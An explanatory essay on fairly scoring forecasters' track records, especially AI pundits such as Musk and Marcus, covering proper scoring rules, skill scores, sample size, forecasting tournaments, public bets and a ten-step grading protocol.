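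Optimists who miss a deadline can still say that they were closer than the skeptics. If AGI arrived in 2032, Musk's predictions would all have been misses, but he would have been off by several years, while someone who had expected it in 2075 would have been off by decades. A record that only counts hits and misses wouldn't show this difference. But if Musk kept saying "next year" until 2032, his last prediction would be nearly perfect however little he knew, so anyone compiling his record would have to measure his error using the first date he gave.

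## Scoring rules, difficulty and forecasts registered in advance

Two forecasters with the same beliefs can have very different hit rates if one makes easier claims. To judge a forecaster's skill, whoever compiles the track record has to estimate how well someone else would have done on the same claims.

### Comparing a forecaster with somebody else

The Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, rewards forecasters for stating the probability they actually believe, which a hit rate doesn't. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and a worse 0.30 if she says 100% to sound sure. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

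A proper scoring rule doesn't stop people from choosing easy questions. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that the Brier score and similar rules don't account for which questions a person chose to forecast. A pundit who says every January that there is a 99% chance of another copyright lawsuit against an AI company will have a nearly perfect score.

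The usual remedy is a skill score, which compares the forecaster's Brier score with the score of a reference forecaster on the same questions:

$$\text{skill score} = 1 - \frac{BS_{\text{forecaster}}}{BS_{\text{reference}}}$$

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who does exactly as well as the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. In this invented example, two pundits each make ten predictions, and the reference is the odds on a prediction market at the time:

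| | Cautious pundit | Bold pundit |
|---|---|---|
| Market's probability for each event | 90% | 50% |
| Pundit's probability for each event | 95% | 70% |
| Events that happened | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Pundit's Brier score | 0.093 | 0.21 |
| Market's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Skill score | −0.03 | 0.16 |

The cautious pundit has the better hit rate and Brier score, but anyone who copied the market would have done slightly better. The bold pundit was wrong three times but still knew something the market didn't.

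The result depends on the reference. If the compiler had compared both pundits with someone who answers 50% to everything, the cautious one would have a skill score of 0.63 and seem far better than the bold one. That reference makes no sense for the cautious pundit's questions, because nobody who knew anything about them would have said 50%.

The skill score is also misleading when the reference is almost certain and turns out to be right. If the market gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, a pundit gives it 3%, and it doesn't happen, the pundit's skill score is −8, even though the two forecasts were only two percentage points apart. A single year can't show which estimate was better. For rare events, the difference between the two Brier scores (here 0.0008) is less misleading.

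Marcus's score of 16 out of 17 on his 2025 predictions shows why the choice of reference forecast matters. He gave no probabilities, only "high confidence". If that meant 90%, his Brier score on those predictions was 0.057, far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But a reader who knew little about AI, expected 2025 to resemble 2024, and also gave every prediction 90% would have the same 0.057, so Marcus's skill score relative to that reader is 0.

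### How much a short list can show

Seventeen predictions are also very few. If they were independent and equally likely to come true, 16 hits out of 17 would be compatible with a chance of about 73% to 99%, using a standard 95% interval. For AI Forecast Ledger's one hit in five, the interval is about 4% to 62%. Both intervals allow only for luck, not for how the predictions were picked or how generously they were graded.

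Suppose, as an illustration, that every prediction on Marcus's list had a 90% chance of coming true. The chance of getting at least 16 right would be

$$17\times 0.9^{16}\times 0.1 + 0.9^{17} \approx 0.48$$

so it would happen about half the time. If each had a 70% chance, it would happen only 2% of the time. His result is therefore decent evidence that the predictions were likelier than 70%. It doesn't show whether they were likely because Marcus understands AI or because he chose safe ones.

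Showing modest skill takes far more predictions than most pundits make. Someone who is right 60% of the time on questions where guessers are right 50% of the time needs about 200 independent predictions for a standard test to have an 80% chance of distinguishing her from a guesser. The State of AI Report makes ten predictions a year, so it would need about 20 years to make that many.

Metaculus regularly has its professional forecasters compete against AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best programs by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points, a statistically significant gap.

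Testing many forecasters at once creates the opposite danger, because some of them will pass by luck. ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI systems and people, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). On some questions, forecasters see the current prediction market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026. If none of them knew more than the market and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 26 would still pass. After allowing for this, Dominus found that none of the 527 had beaten the price, and 442 had done worse than if they had copied it.

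Related predictions make a short list even shorter. If $n$ predictions have an average correlation of $\rho$ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always succeed or fail together), they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With an average correlation of 0.3, Marcus's 17 predictions would be worth about three. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but the three about unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors are clearly related.

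The survey of 2025 forecasts that Cotra answered had five questions about benchmark scores. Epoch AI notes that these scores tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect a model's general capability. If the correlation between any two of them were 0.5, the five questions would provide less evidence than two independent questions.

### Questions that the pundits didn't choose

In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. By 2003, 284 experts had given him more than 82,000 probabilities, and he described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock wrote the questions, so the experts could not choose only safe predictions. He asked, for example, whether apartheid would end without violence and whether Canada would break up. Many questions had three possible answers, such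 as economic growth staying about the same, rising or falling.

On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave each of the three answers the same chance. Simple statistical rules that extended recent trends did better. About 15% of the events that the experts called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain didn't. People forecasting within their own specialty were hardly better than well-informed people from other fields.

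Some experts did better than others, and their politics didn't explain why. Tetlock distinguished two styles of thinking, using names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" combine many smaller ones and doubt themselves more. The foxes were more accurate, especially on long-range questions. The experts whom journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the obscure ones. Confident hedgehogs make better television guests, so readers who rely on the most quoted experts may be relying on less accurate ones.

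Tetlock also recorded how experts explained their mistakes. They said that the predicted event had almost happened, that it was merely late, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that they had made the safer mistake. Any of these can be true, but experts who had been right rarely said that they had almost been wrong or that a shock had rescued them, so they were using these excuses mainly when they had been wrong. Hinton described his forecast about radiologists as "wrong on timing but not direction", which is one of the excuses Tetlock heard most.

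Tetlock tested whether the experts were learning from their mistakes by asking some of them, in advance, how likely an outcome would be if their own view was correct and how likely if a rival view was. Suppose a pundit is 80% sure that AI progress is slowing, and says that a big jump in test scores would be four times as likely if he is wrong. If the jump comes, his odds of being right should fall from 4 to 1 to even, which means his confidence should fall to 50%. The experts changed their minds much less than their earlier estimates implied they should, and the hedgehogs changed theirs least.

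From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran four tournaments in which five university teams answered the same questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Each year it put the most accurate 2% into elite teams and called them superforecasters. If they had only been lucky, most of them would have slipped back towards the average the next year, but they became more accurate. Some of the improvement may have come from working in elite teams rather than from individual skill.

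### AI forecasts written down in advance

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI test scores in August 2021 from Hypermind, a platform where people compete to predict events. The tests included MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. Forecasters predicted the best score that AI would reach by June 30 of each of the next four years. For the first year, they predicted about 13% on MATH, and the best actual score was 50%.

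Steinhardt had also been too pessimistic, so in July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023, with full probability distributions and his reasons. The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, so neither was far from the middle. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did better than he did on MATH but worst overall, because the MMLU result fell far outside their range. Steinhardt acknowledged that he was judging by only two results.

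He also compared AI experts with superforecasters, using forecasts from FRI's 2022 tournament. The tournament had asked about 2024 and he was writing in summer 2023, so he used Metaculus's forecasts for 2024 in place of the actual results. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the level that superforecasters had thought only 5% likely to be exceeded, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts' equivalent level. He concluded that the experts had done better, though he thought they had probably been overconfident too.

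Forecasters being compared need the same information as well as the same questions. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of MATH passing 55% by 2024. They had missed Minerva, a Google model that raised the best score from 7% to 50% that summer, while many of them were answering. The experts may have seemed wiser partly because they heard about Minerva sooner. Hypermind's forecasters, however, had a month longer than Steinhardt and still did worse on MMLU.

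Because Steinhardt published his reasons, he could grade those too. He had expected larger models and better methods of step-by-step reasoning to raise the MATH score, and they did. He forgot that companies would also train the models on more data. A forecaster who gets the right number for the wrong reason could score just as well, but readers would have less cause to trust the next forecast.

The tournament's questions have since begun to settle, and the results mostly confirm Steinhardt's early verdict. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports on the first 38 of its 172 questions. The 169 participants had given these probabilities to the AI results that occurred:

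| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more, but the size of the gap depends on the scoring rule. On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, so the experts' error is about an eighth smaller. The other common rule, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalizes near-certain forecasts much more heavily when they are wrong. Under that rule, the scores are 2.5 and 3.8, and the experts' error is about a third smaller.

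These four questions are closely related, though, and the experts may have done better on them only because they expected faster change. The tournament also asked about climate technology, where that expectation made the experts less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the experts by more. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate.

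Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Similar rules had also done at least as well as individual forecasters in Tetlock's earlier study. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

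The organizers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose estimates of long-term dangers, such as human extinction, deserved more trust. It didn't, because accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave similar long-term estimates. There may be no link between accuracy and long-term estimates, but 38 questions, several with correlated outcomes, measure accuracy imprecisely, which would make a real link harder to detect.

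The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since found experts too pessimistic again, though on much weaker evidence. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert, surveyed in late 2025, expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that it did so by solving five of only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that could solve only 15% of such problems in the long run could plausibly get five of 15 right. The experts' forecast of the score was too low, but they may have underestimated AI's programming ability by less than the score suggests.

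Forecasts written in advance also let researchers check whether people are as sure as they should be. Some participants in the survey of 2025 forecasts gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. According to Epoch AI, 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained it, but only 58% of those for AI companies' revenue did. The average over the seven questions was 77%, close to the intended 80%. However, far fewer than half of the participants gave ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

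### Public bets

A bet also registers a forecast in advance, and its terms usually define a hit in more detail than a pundit's prediction does. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American economic output per person, adjusted for inflation, would grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it wouldn't. The terms name the official data series and specify which revision of the figures to use if the result is close. They exclude rebounds from a recession and count only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

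At odds of 4 to 1, the bet is worth taking for MacAskill's side if they think the chance of such growth is above 20%, so they needn't think it is likely. A compiler who recorded the bet as "MacAskill predicted explosive growth by 2033" and later marked it as a miss could be treating a 25% forecast as a 100% forecast.

The odds of a bet also don't show either side's forecast. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt thinks he has about a one in four chance of winning, while his opponent, Marcus (not Gary Marcus), puts Remmelt's chance at about 4%. Both would accept any odds in between. They also agree that AI will progress more gradually than some people claim, so it would be wrong to read the bet as a skeptic against an optimist.

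The best-known bet about AI is probably the one between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, which include following the plot of a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary English, and making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery with little or no human help. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

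The odds make sense for Brundage only if he is more than 91% sure of winning, while Marcus should accept them if he thinks Brundage's chance is anything below 91%. The two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The stakes are also smaller than they look, because both have promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the bet decides only who picks the charity.

On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, which is still open, 54 forecasters together gave Marcus an 83% chance. Brundage's forecast can be compared with theirs, whereas most pundits' predictions have no such reference. If AI does eight of the tasks, Brundage's Brier score will be below 0.01 and the crowd's will be 0.69. If it doesn't, his will be at least 0.83 and the crowd's will be 0.03. Either gap would be striking, but it would come from only one question.

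It would also be a crude verdict. Three of the ten tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize, and Brundage can't win unless AI manages at least one of them. If it does only the other seven, he loses just as he would if it did none. The judges also have broad discretion, because they have to decide whether a task was feasible at modest cost even if nobody has built a system to do it. The two graders of the 2016 expert survey avoided that kind of judgment.

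### Who writes the questions and who answers them

Asking everyone the same questions removes most of the difficulty problem, but whoever writes the questions still decides which disagreements get tested. Epoch AI says the survey for 2025 tracks something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, in which AI first automates AI research and then becomes dangerous. About half of the survey therefore covered benchmarks related to AI research, and little of it tested skeptics' doubt that high scores lead to useful products.

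Question writers also can't foresee everything. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people. The median forecast was 40%, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question couldn't be settled. Steinhardt had a similar problem with MATH. Weeks after his deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% using a tool for running code, and commenters disagreed about whether tools should count towards the later deadlines. One of FRI's questions for 2030 asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. It will be easy to settle, but the answer may depend as much on Bostrom's judgment as on progress in AI.

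The people who agree to take part aren't typical either. Of the participants in the survey for 2025, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Three quarters of all participants saw more than a 10% chance that AI better than humans at everything would lead to something like human extinction. Steinhardt suspected that experts who bother to register forecasts are more likely to be right than those who don't. He had earlier thought experts were bad at forecasting, but he had based that on what they said in hallways. The best-informed people may also decline to forecast. One participant in FRI's tournament skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public did.

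Most prominent pundits don't enter tournaments, though Cotra came third in the survey for 2025 and Peter Wildeford, a well-known forecaster, came 14th. Marcus recommended the survey's questions to his readers and said that Metaculus was setting up a page for his own predictions. Others decline even when offered a bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his AI forecasts in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, and he doesn't seem to have accepted. Someone who is already famous has little to gain from a tournament, because few people will hear about a win, while critics will bring up a loss to a hobbyist for years.

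Compilers can score pundits without their cooperation if they have a reference forecast for each prediction. AI may make these forecasts easy to produce, by estimating how likely each claim looked on the day the pundit made it. In late 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still led the best AI on ForecastBench by a modest margin. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. For old claims, though, a current model's training data may include the outcome, which could bias its estimates much as hindsight biases people's.

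Companies that build AI forecasters try to avoid hindsight bias by giving their systems only information from before the event. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, one of these companies, Preseen, is also trying to score news pundits' track records to decide which pundits its forecasts should take into account. Those scores would still depend on which predictions the pundits chose to make.

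## A fair scoring protocol, step by step

Most pundits never enter a forecasting tournament, so a scorer has to work from what they said in interviews, columns and posts. The scorer has to make the choices that a tournament's organizers would have made in advance, but can make most of them before knowing whose score they will help.

People have already tried large parts of this method. In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air*, Donaldson, Doubleday and other Hamilton College students graded predictions that American columnists, politicians and talk show guests made around the 2008 election. They covered 472 predictions by 26 people, most of whom did no better than a coin flip, according to Poynter's *Claim Krugman top prognosticator, Cal Thomas worst*. Tetlock (2015), in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, proposed that politically balanced panels of readers turn famous commentators'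 vague remarks into probabilities, and published examples from four commentators. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, described it as in the early stages of planning.

Those two projects, Arb's study of three science fiction writers and some remedies for hindsight bias together suggest ten steps:

| Step | Bias it reduces | Main cost | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose people by a fixed rule | Picking people known for hits or misses | May leave out someone readers care about | Donaldson and colleagues |
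| 2. Fix the texts and dates | Picking a convenient quotation or year | One period can favor one camp | Donaldson and colleagues |
| 3. Extract every prediction | Keeping only the memorable ones | A lot of reading | Donaldson and colleagues; Arb |
| 4. Merge restatements | Counting one belief many times | Can hide changes of mind | Donaldson and colleagues, in part |
| 5. Write criteria without knowing the speaker or outcome | Hindsight and partisanship | Suitable writers are scarce | Tetlock's panels read remarks before the outcome; hiding the speaker is a proposal |
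| 6. Attach old odds or blind difficulty ratings | Rewarding safe claims | Old odds rarely match the claim | Arb rated difficulty, knowing the outcomes; blind ratings are a proposal |
| 7. Fix the grading date and a rule for open claims | Counting early hits before late misses | Years of waiting | Metaculus, for its own questions |
| 8. Use graders from both camps | Partisan verdicts | Recruiting them, and more disputes | Tetlock, for reading remarks; for verdicts, a proposal |
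| 9. Let the speaker reply | Misreading | Speakers may reinterpret a miss | Tetlock planned it; Arb paid readers for corrections |
| 10. Publish everything | Hidden choices | Work, and endless arguments | Arb, for its predictions and verdicts |

Two predictions about the end of 2025 show how well these steps work. In April 2024, Elon Musk told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that he guessed AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Around New Year 2025, Marcus predicted with "high confidence" that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

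### People, texts and dates

Donaldson and colleagues started with 22 of the most widely read columnists (ten liberals, ten conservatives and two independents) and the 36 guests who had appeared at least five times on three Sunday talk shows. Two people were on both lists, and the researchers used a random number generator to pick from the remaining 56. A compiler of AI predictions could start with everyone whom three named newspapers quoted about the future of AI at least five times in 2024. Musk would surely be on that list, and Marcus probably would too. This rule keeps the compiler's taste out of the selection, but the list still depends on whom journalists quote, and they like to quote confident people.

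Someone who scored only Musk's claim and Marcus's would learn very little about which man forecasts better, since people discuss both claims partly because of how they turned out.

For each person, the students read every television appearance in a 16-month period, or a random 20 if there were more than 20, and normally a random 20 columns. Fixed dates stop a compiler from choosing someone's best or worst year, but any single period can favor one side. Democrats won the 2008 election, and the students noted that the Democrats Chuck Schumer, Nancy Pelosi and Ed Rendell scored well partly because they had backed their own party. A year of rapid AI progress would similarly raise optimists' scores, so a fair record needs several separate periods.

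A record limited to 2024 would include Musk's interview and might miss Marcus's list by a day. Marcus also wrote his list expecting people to check it, while Musk was talking in an interview. If the record includes only newsletters from one person and only interviews from the other, the newsletter writer will probably look more careful.

### Finding the predictions and merging repeats

To find predictions, the students made a dictionary of words that people use when predicting and rated each word from 1 (the event will not happen) to 5 (it certainly will). They added words as they came across them and deleted "would", because columnists mostly used it for things that could no longer happen, such as whom Hillary Clinton would have picked as her running mate. Two students read each pundit's material separately and then agreed on a list of about 18 predictions per pundit.

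A complete search turns up claims that nobody quotes. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year* (2024) reports that Musk told Tangen AI would probably exceed the abilities of all humans within five years. HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024) reports that he also expected his company xAI to finish training the next version of its chatbot, Grok, by May. The Grok prediction is by far the easiest of these to grade, but someone working from memory would miss it.

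HeraldLIVE also quotes a second version of Musk's main claim from that interview, that AI smarter than the smartest human was "probably next year, within two years". Both versions are about the same event, so the compiler should count them as one prediction. The compiler should list Musk's 2025 statement that such AI might arrive that year, or else the next "for sure", as a revision of the original claim. A drawback of merging is that someone who sensibly changes his forecast is still graded on the old one. Publishing the revisions with their dates would let readers judge how well he updated.

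The students marked repeats but seem to have counted them anyway. They credited Hank Paulson, then Treasury secretary, with 16 correct predictions out of 22, although they said many of the 22 expressed the same thought in different words.

The predictions on Marcus's list are harder to merge. The list also includes the prediction that AGI would not arrive in 2025, and Marcus and Brundage agree that an AI able to do eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence of AGI. Anyone who expected the AGI prediction to come true would not have been surprised if the task prediction did too. But the two claims are different, because an AI that could do five tasks would have refuted the task prediction without being AGI. The compiler could keep both and publish a second score that counts each group of related claims as one.

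### Writing the criteria

Next, people who don't know the speaker or the outcome write down what would count as a hit. They get the passage without the speaker's name, plus other texts from before the claim. A writer who dislikes Musk might otherwise choose the strictest reading of his words. Marcus's claim includes his own name, so the compiler would have to replace "Marcus-Brundage tasks" with the ten tasks themselves.

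The writers need the original words, because journalists change them. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, wrote that Musk expected large language models to surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025. Musk's sentence included "probably" and "around" and didn't mention large language models. The Irish Times made the forecast conditional on enough electricity and hardware. Musk did say that shortages of both were holding AI back, but his widely quoted sentence has no condition.

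A condition like that can keep a failed forecast from being scored. Donaldson and colleagues dropped every prediction whose "if" part did not come true. Under that rule, a grader who accepts the condition could drop Musk's claim by arguing that chips were scarce. The criteria writers should read the full interview and decide whether Musk was stating a condition or just describing the industry. If they decide it was a condition, they also have to specify how much hardware would have been enough, which Musk did not do.

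The deadline is easier to settle. "Around the end of next year" could reasonably stretch into the first months of 2026, and "within two years" runs to April 2026, so the writers can use the later date. If AI was not smarter than any one human by April 2026, the claim was a miss under either version.

The writers would have the most trouble with "smarter". If AI only has to know more facts than any one person, it arguably qualified before Musk spoke, so he can't have meant that. If it has to beat the best human at every intellectual task, he was predicting something much stronger, since no one person is the best at everything. In the interview he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human, which suggests an ability as general as a person's.

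One possible criterion is that AI does better than each of ten accomplished people on most of 20 intellectual tasks. The verdict would then depend on the tasks. An AI from early 2026 might well pass if the tasks included translating documents and answering exam questions, and fail if they included running a long project or noticing its own mistakes. *2025 in AI predictions* graded a slightly different 2024 sentence by Musk, which lacked the word "around", as "mostly false", and noted that AI's uneven abilities made the prediction hard to evaluate. Even a careful criterion requires someone to choose the tasks, though it makes that choice public.

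Marcus's claim is much more detailed. Its ten tasks include answering questions about a new novel, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as requiring expert ability, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. To refute the claim, a single system had to do five of the ten, so a system that could do none of the four hardest needed to do five of the other six.

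The criteria writers would still have to settle three things about Marcus's claim. The first is whether a chatbot that calls on other programs is a "single system". The second is whether "solve" means that somebody did the task or only that somebody could have. The bet requires only that the task be feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The third is which wording to use, since the two men later clarified the task on obituaries and softened the one on proofs. The writers should use the wording from the day of Marcus's claim and note whether the later wording would change the verdict.

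### Difficulty and dates

Odds from the time show how safe a claim was. The 17% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage in January 2025 was for eight tasks by the end of 2027, not five by the end of 2025, but it puts a rough limit on how likely they can have thought Marcus's claim was to fail. If an AI had done five tasks by the end of 2025, Brundage would probably have had at least an even chance of getting to eight two years later. If $p$ is the chance of five tasks by the end of 2025, then

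$$p \times 0.5 \le 0.17, \quad\text{so}\quad p \le 0.34$$

The forecasters should therefore have given Marcus's claim at least 66%. The real figure was probably much higher, because Brundage could also have won without five tasks being done so early. If "high confidence" means 90%, Marcus's Brier score on the claim is 0.01. The forecasters would score 0.12 if they gave it 66% and 0.0025 if they gave it 95%. So Marcus did either much better than the crowd or very slightly worse, and we can't tell which from these odds.

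For Musk's claim, a compiler would have to find a prediction market question from spring 2024 with a similar definition of "smarter". If there isn't one, the compiler could ask people to rate the claim's difficulty without telling them who made it. But anyone who has paid attention to AI since then would know how the claim turned out, and anyone who hasn't may not be a good judge of what was likely in 2024. For famous claims, old odds on a slightly different question are therefore often the better choice.

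The grading date for both claims can be May 1, 2026, after the last deadline that Musk's words allow. His prediction about AI exceeding all humans combined isn't due until April 2029. The record should list it as open and leave it out of the hit rate, even if it comes true early, until the compiler can grade all the claims due that year. (Survival analysis can compare forecasters in the meantime if they gave probabilities for each year.)

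Many predictions, including most of those Arb collected, have no date. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. That is defensible for writers from the last century, whose predictions have mostly had time to come true. Doing it to a living pundit would give him a deadline he never accepted, so his undated claims should go on the list of unscorable ones.

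### Verdicts and replies

At least four people should grade each claim, with equal numbers of skeptics and optimists, and each should write down a verdict and a reason before seeing anyone else's. Donaldson and colleagues had two people review each pundit, but they settled their differences in discussion and reported the final list, which doesn't show how often they had disagreed.

The graders would probably agree on the verdict for Marcus's claim even if they disagreed about individual tasks. *2025 in AI predictions* marked it correct, saying that AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, wrote that no system solved more than four tasks, "or maybe any". Neither source gives test results for its verdict, which is a weakness, especially if a task counts whenever somebody could have built a system to do it. But a grader who counts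 one task as solved would have to find four more to change the verdict.

The verdict on Musk's claim depends on the criterion, and graders from opposing camps are likely to disagree if the criterion is at all open to interpretation. The record should then report each grade, because a reader learns more from three misses and one partial than from a compromise verdict of "mostly false".

The speaker should get two chances to reply. Before grading, he can object that the criteria misrepresent him. Tetlock planned to publish his panels' readings and invite the commentators to correct them. This would have helped with Marcus's predictions for 2024, because he and Habryka argued about what "profits" meant only after Habryka had scored them. After grading, the speaker can correct errors of fact. In both cases, he should have to support his objection with evidence from before the outcome. If Musk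 had said in another interview that week that his forecast depended on the supply of chips, that would count. An explanation he first gave in 2026 would go into the record beside the verdict without changing it.

### Publishing how the result could change

Compilers should publish every item, including those that nobody could score. For example, Donaldson and colleagues write that the columnist David Brooks made 29 predictions, but the box beside their text lists 19, of which 13 were correct. Thirteen correct would be 68% of 19 but 45% of 29, and a reader needs the full list to know which total is right.

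A single hit rate also hides how much depends on the compiler's choices. Karnofsky published hit rates for several groups of predictions, along with the number that were ambiguous or near misses. Counting those as wrong gives the second row of this table:

| Predictions counted | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All resolved, leaving out ambiguous ones and near misses | 44% | 47% | 32% |
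| All resolved, counting ambiguous ones and near misses as wrong | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Only technology | 73% | 51% | 41% |
| Only difficult ones | 48% | 58% | 6% |
| Difficult, about technology, with a definite date | 83% | 55% | 0% |

Heinlein comes last in every row, so that result is fairly solid. Asimov and Clarke change places three times. Someone who wanted Asimov to win could publish only the row on technology, and readers couldn't tell that Clarke did better overall. The last row, which looks the most rigorous, contains only six of Asimov's predictions and one of Heinlein's.

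Compilers should at least show the score under stricter and looser criteria, with partly correct predictions counted as hits and as misses, and with related claims merged and kept separate.

### What "probably" means

Musk said "probably", and critics of this kind of scoring object that nobody can turn that into a number. Research on how people read such words partly supports this objection. In 1951, after the CIA analyst Sherman Kent and his colleagues had written that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility", Kent asked those who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a later test, NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports put numbers on a list of such phrases, and their figures for "probably" differed by tens of percentage points.

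People often misread probability words even when the words are defined. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for a chance above 90%, but the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that the public usually takes it to mean a considerably lower chance. Other experiments have found that people give a word like "likely" a higher number when the event is common than when it is rare. A panel might therefore put a lower number on "probably" when Musk uses it about superhuman AI than when someone uses it about a copyright lawsuit, which would reduce the penalty for the bolder forecast.

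Tetlock's panels had the same difficulty. They thought "distinct possibility" could mean anything from 20% to 80%. When the economist Larry Summers wrote that the risks "tilt heavily" toward inflation below official targets, they read this as 70% to 99%, and Tetlock used the midpoint, 85%. Superforecasters gave the event 72%. If it happened, Summers's Brier score would be 0.02 at 85% and the superforecasters' would be 0.08, so he would beat them. At 70%, his score would be 0.09 and he would lose. Who scored better would therefore depend on which number in the panel's range was used.

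A compiler should therefore calculate the score at both ends of the range and claim a difference only if it holds at both. In Musk's case it does. If "probably" means anything from 55% to 90% and his claim was a miss, his Brier score is between 0.30 and 0.81. Someone who had given the claim 5% would score 0.0025. Even if "my guess" lowers Musk's probability to 35%, his score is 0.12, which is still far worse. The meaning of "probably" matters much more when two forecasters' probabilities are close.

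When a pundit has made enough claims, a compiler can count how often the things he calls "probable" happen instead of guessing what probability he meant. If 8 of 40 happen, readers can treat his "probably" as about 20%. This is a proposal, and few people make enough gradable predictions for it to work.

### Cost, vagueness and hindsight

The protocol takes a lot of work. Spicer puts Arb's study at eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. Collecting should be much faster for living pundits, because most of what they say is online, but the other steps still take time. With 20 pundits and 25 claims each, if two people spend 20 minutes each on a claim's criteria and four graders spend ten minutes each on the verdict, the work comes to 80 minutes per claim, or about 17 weeks in total for someone working 40 hours a week.

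Language models could do some of the extraction, though with the weaknesses that Spicer found. Sampling is safer. Scoring ten random claims per pundit would cut the work to under seven weeks without favoring anyone, whereas letting the compiler choose ten "important" claims would bring back the selection effect. Ten claims give only a rough estimate of a pundit's hit rate, however. For a single blog post about one pundit, the full protocol is probably not worth the effort. Fixing the texts and dates and publishing every item would take a few extra hours and remove much of the bias.

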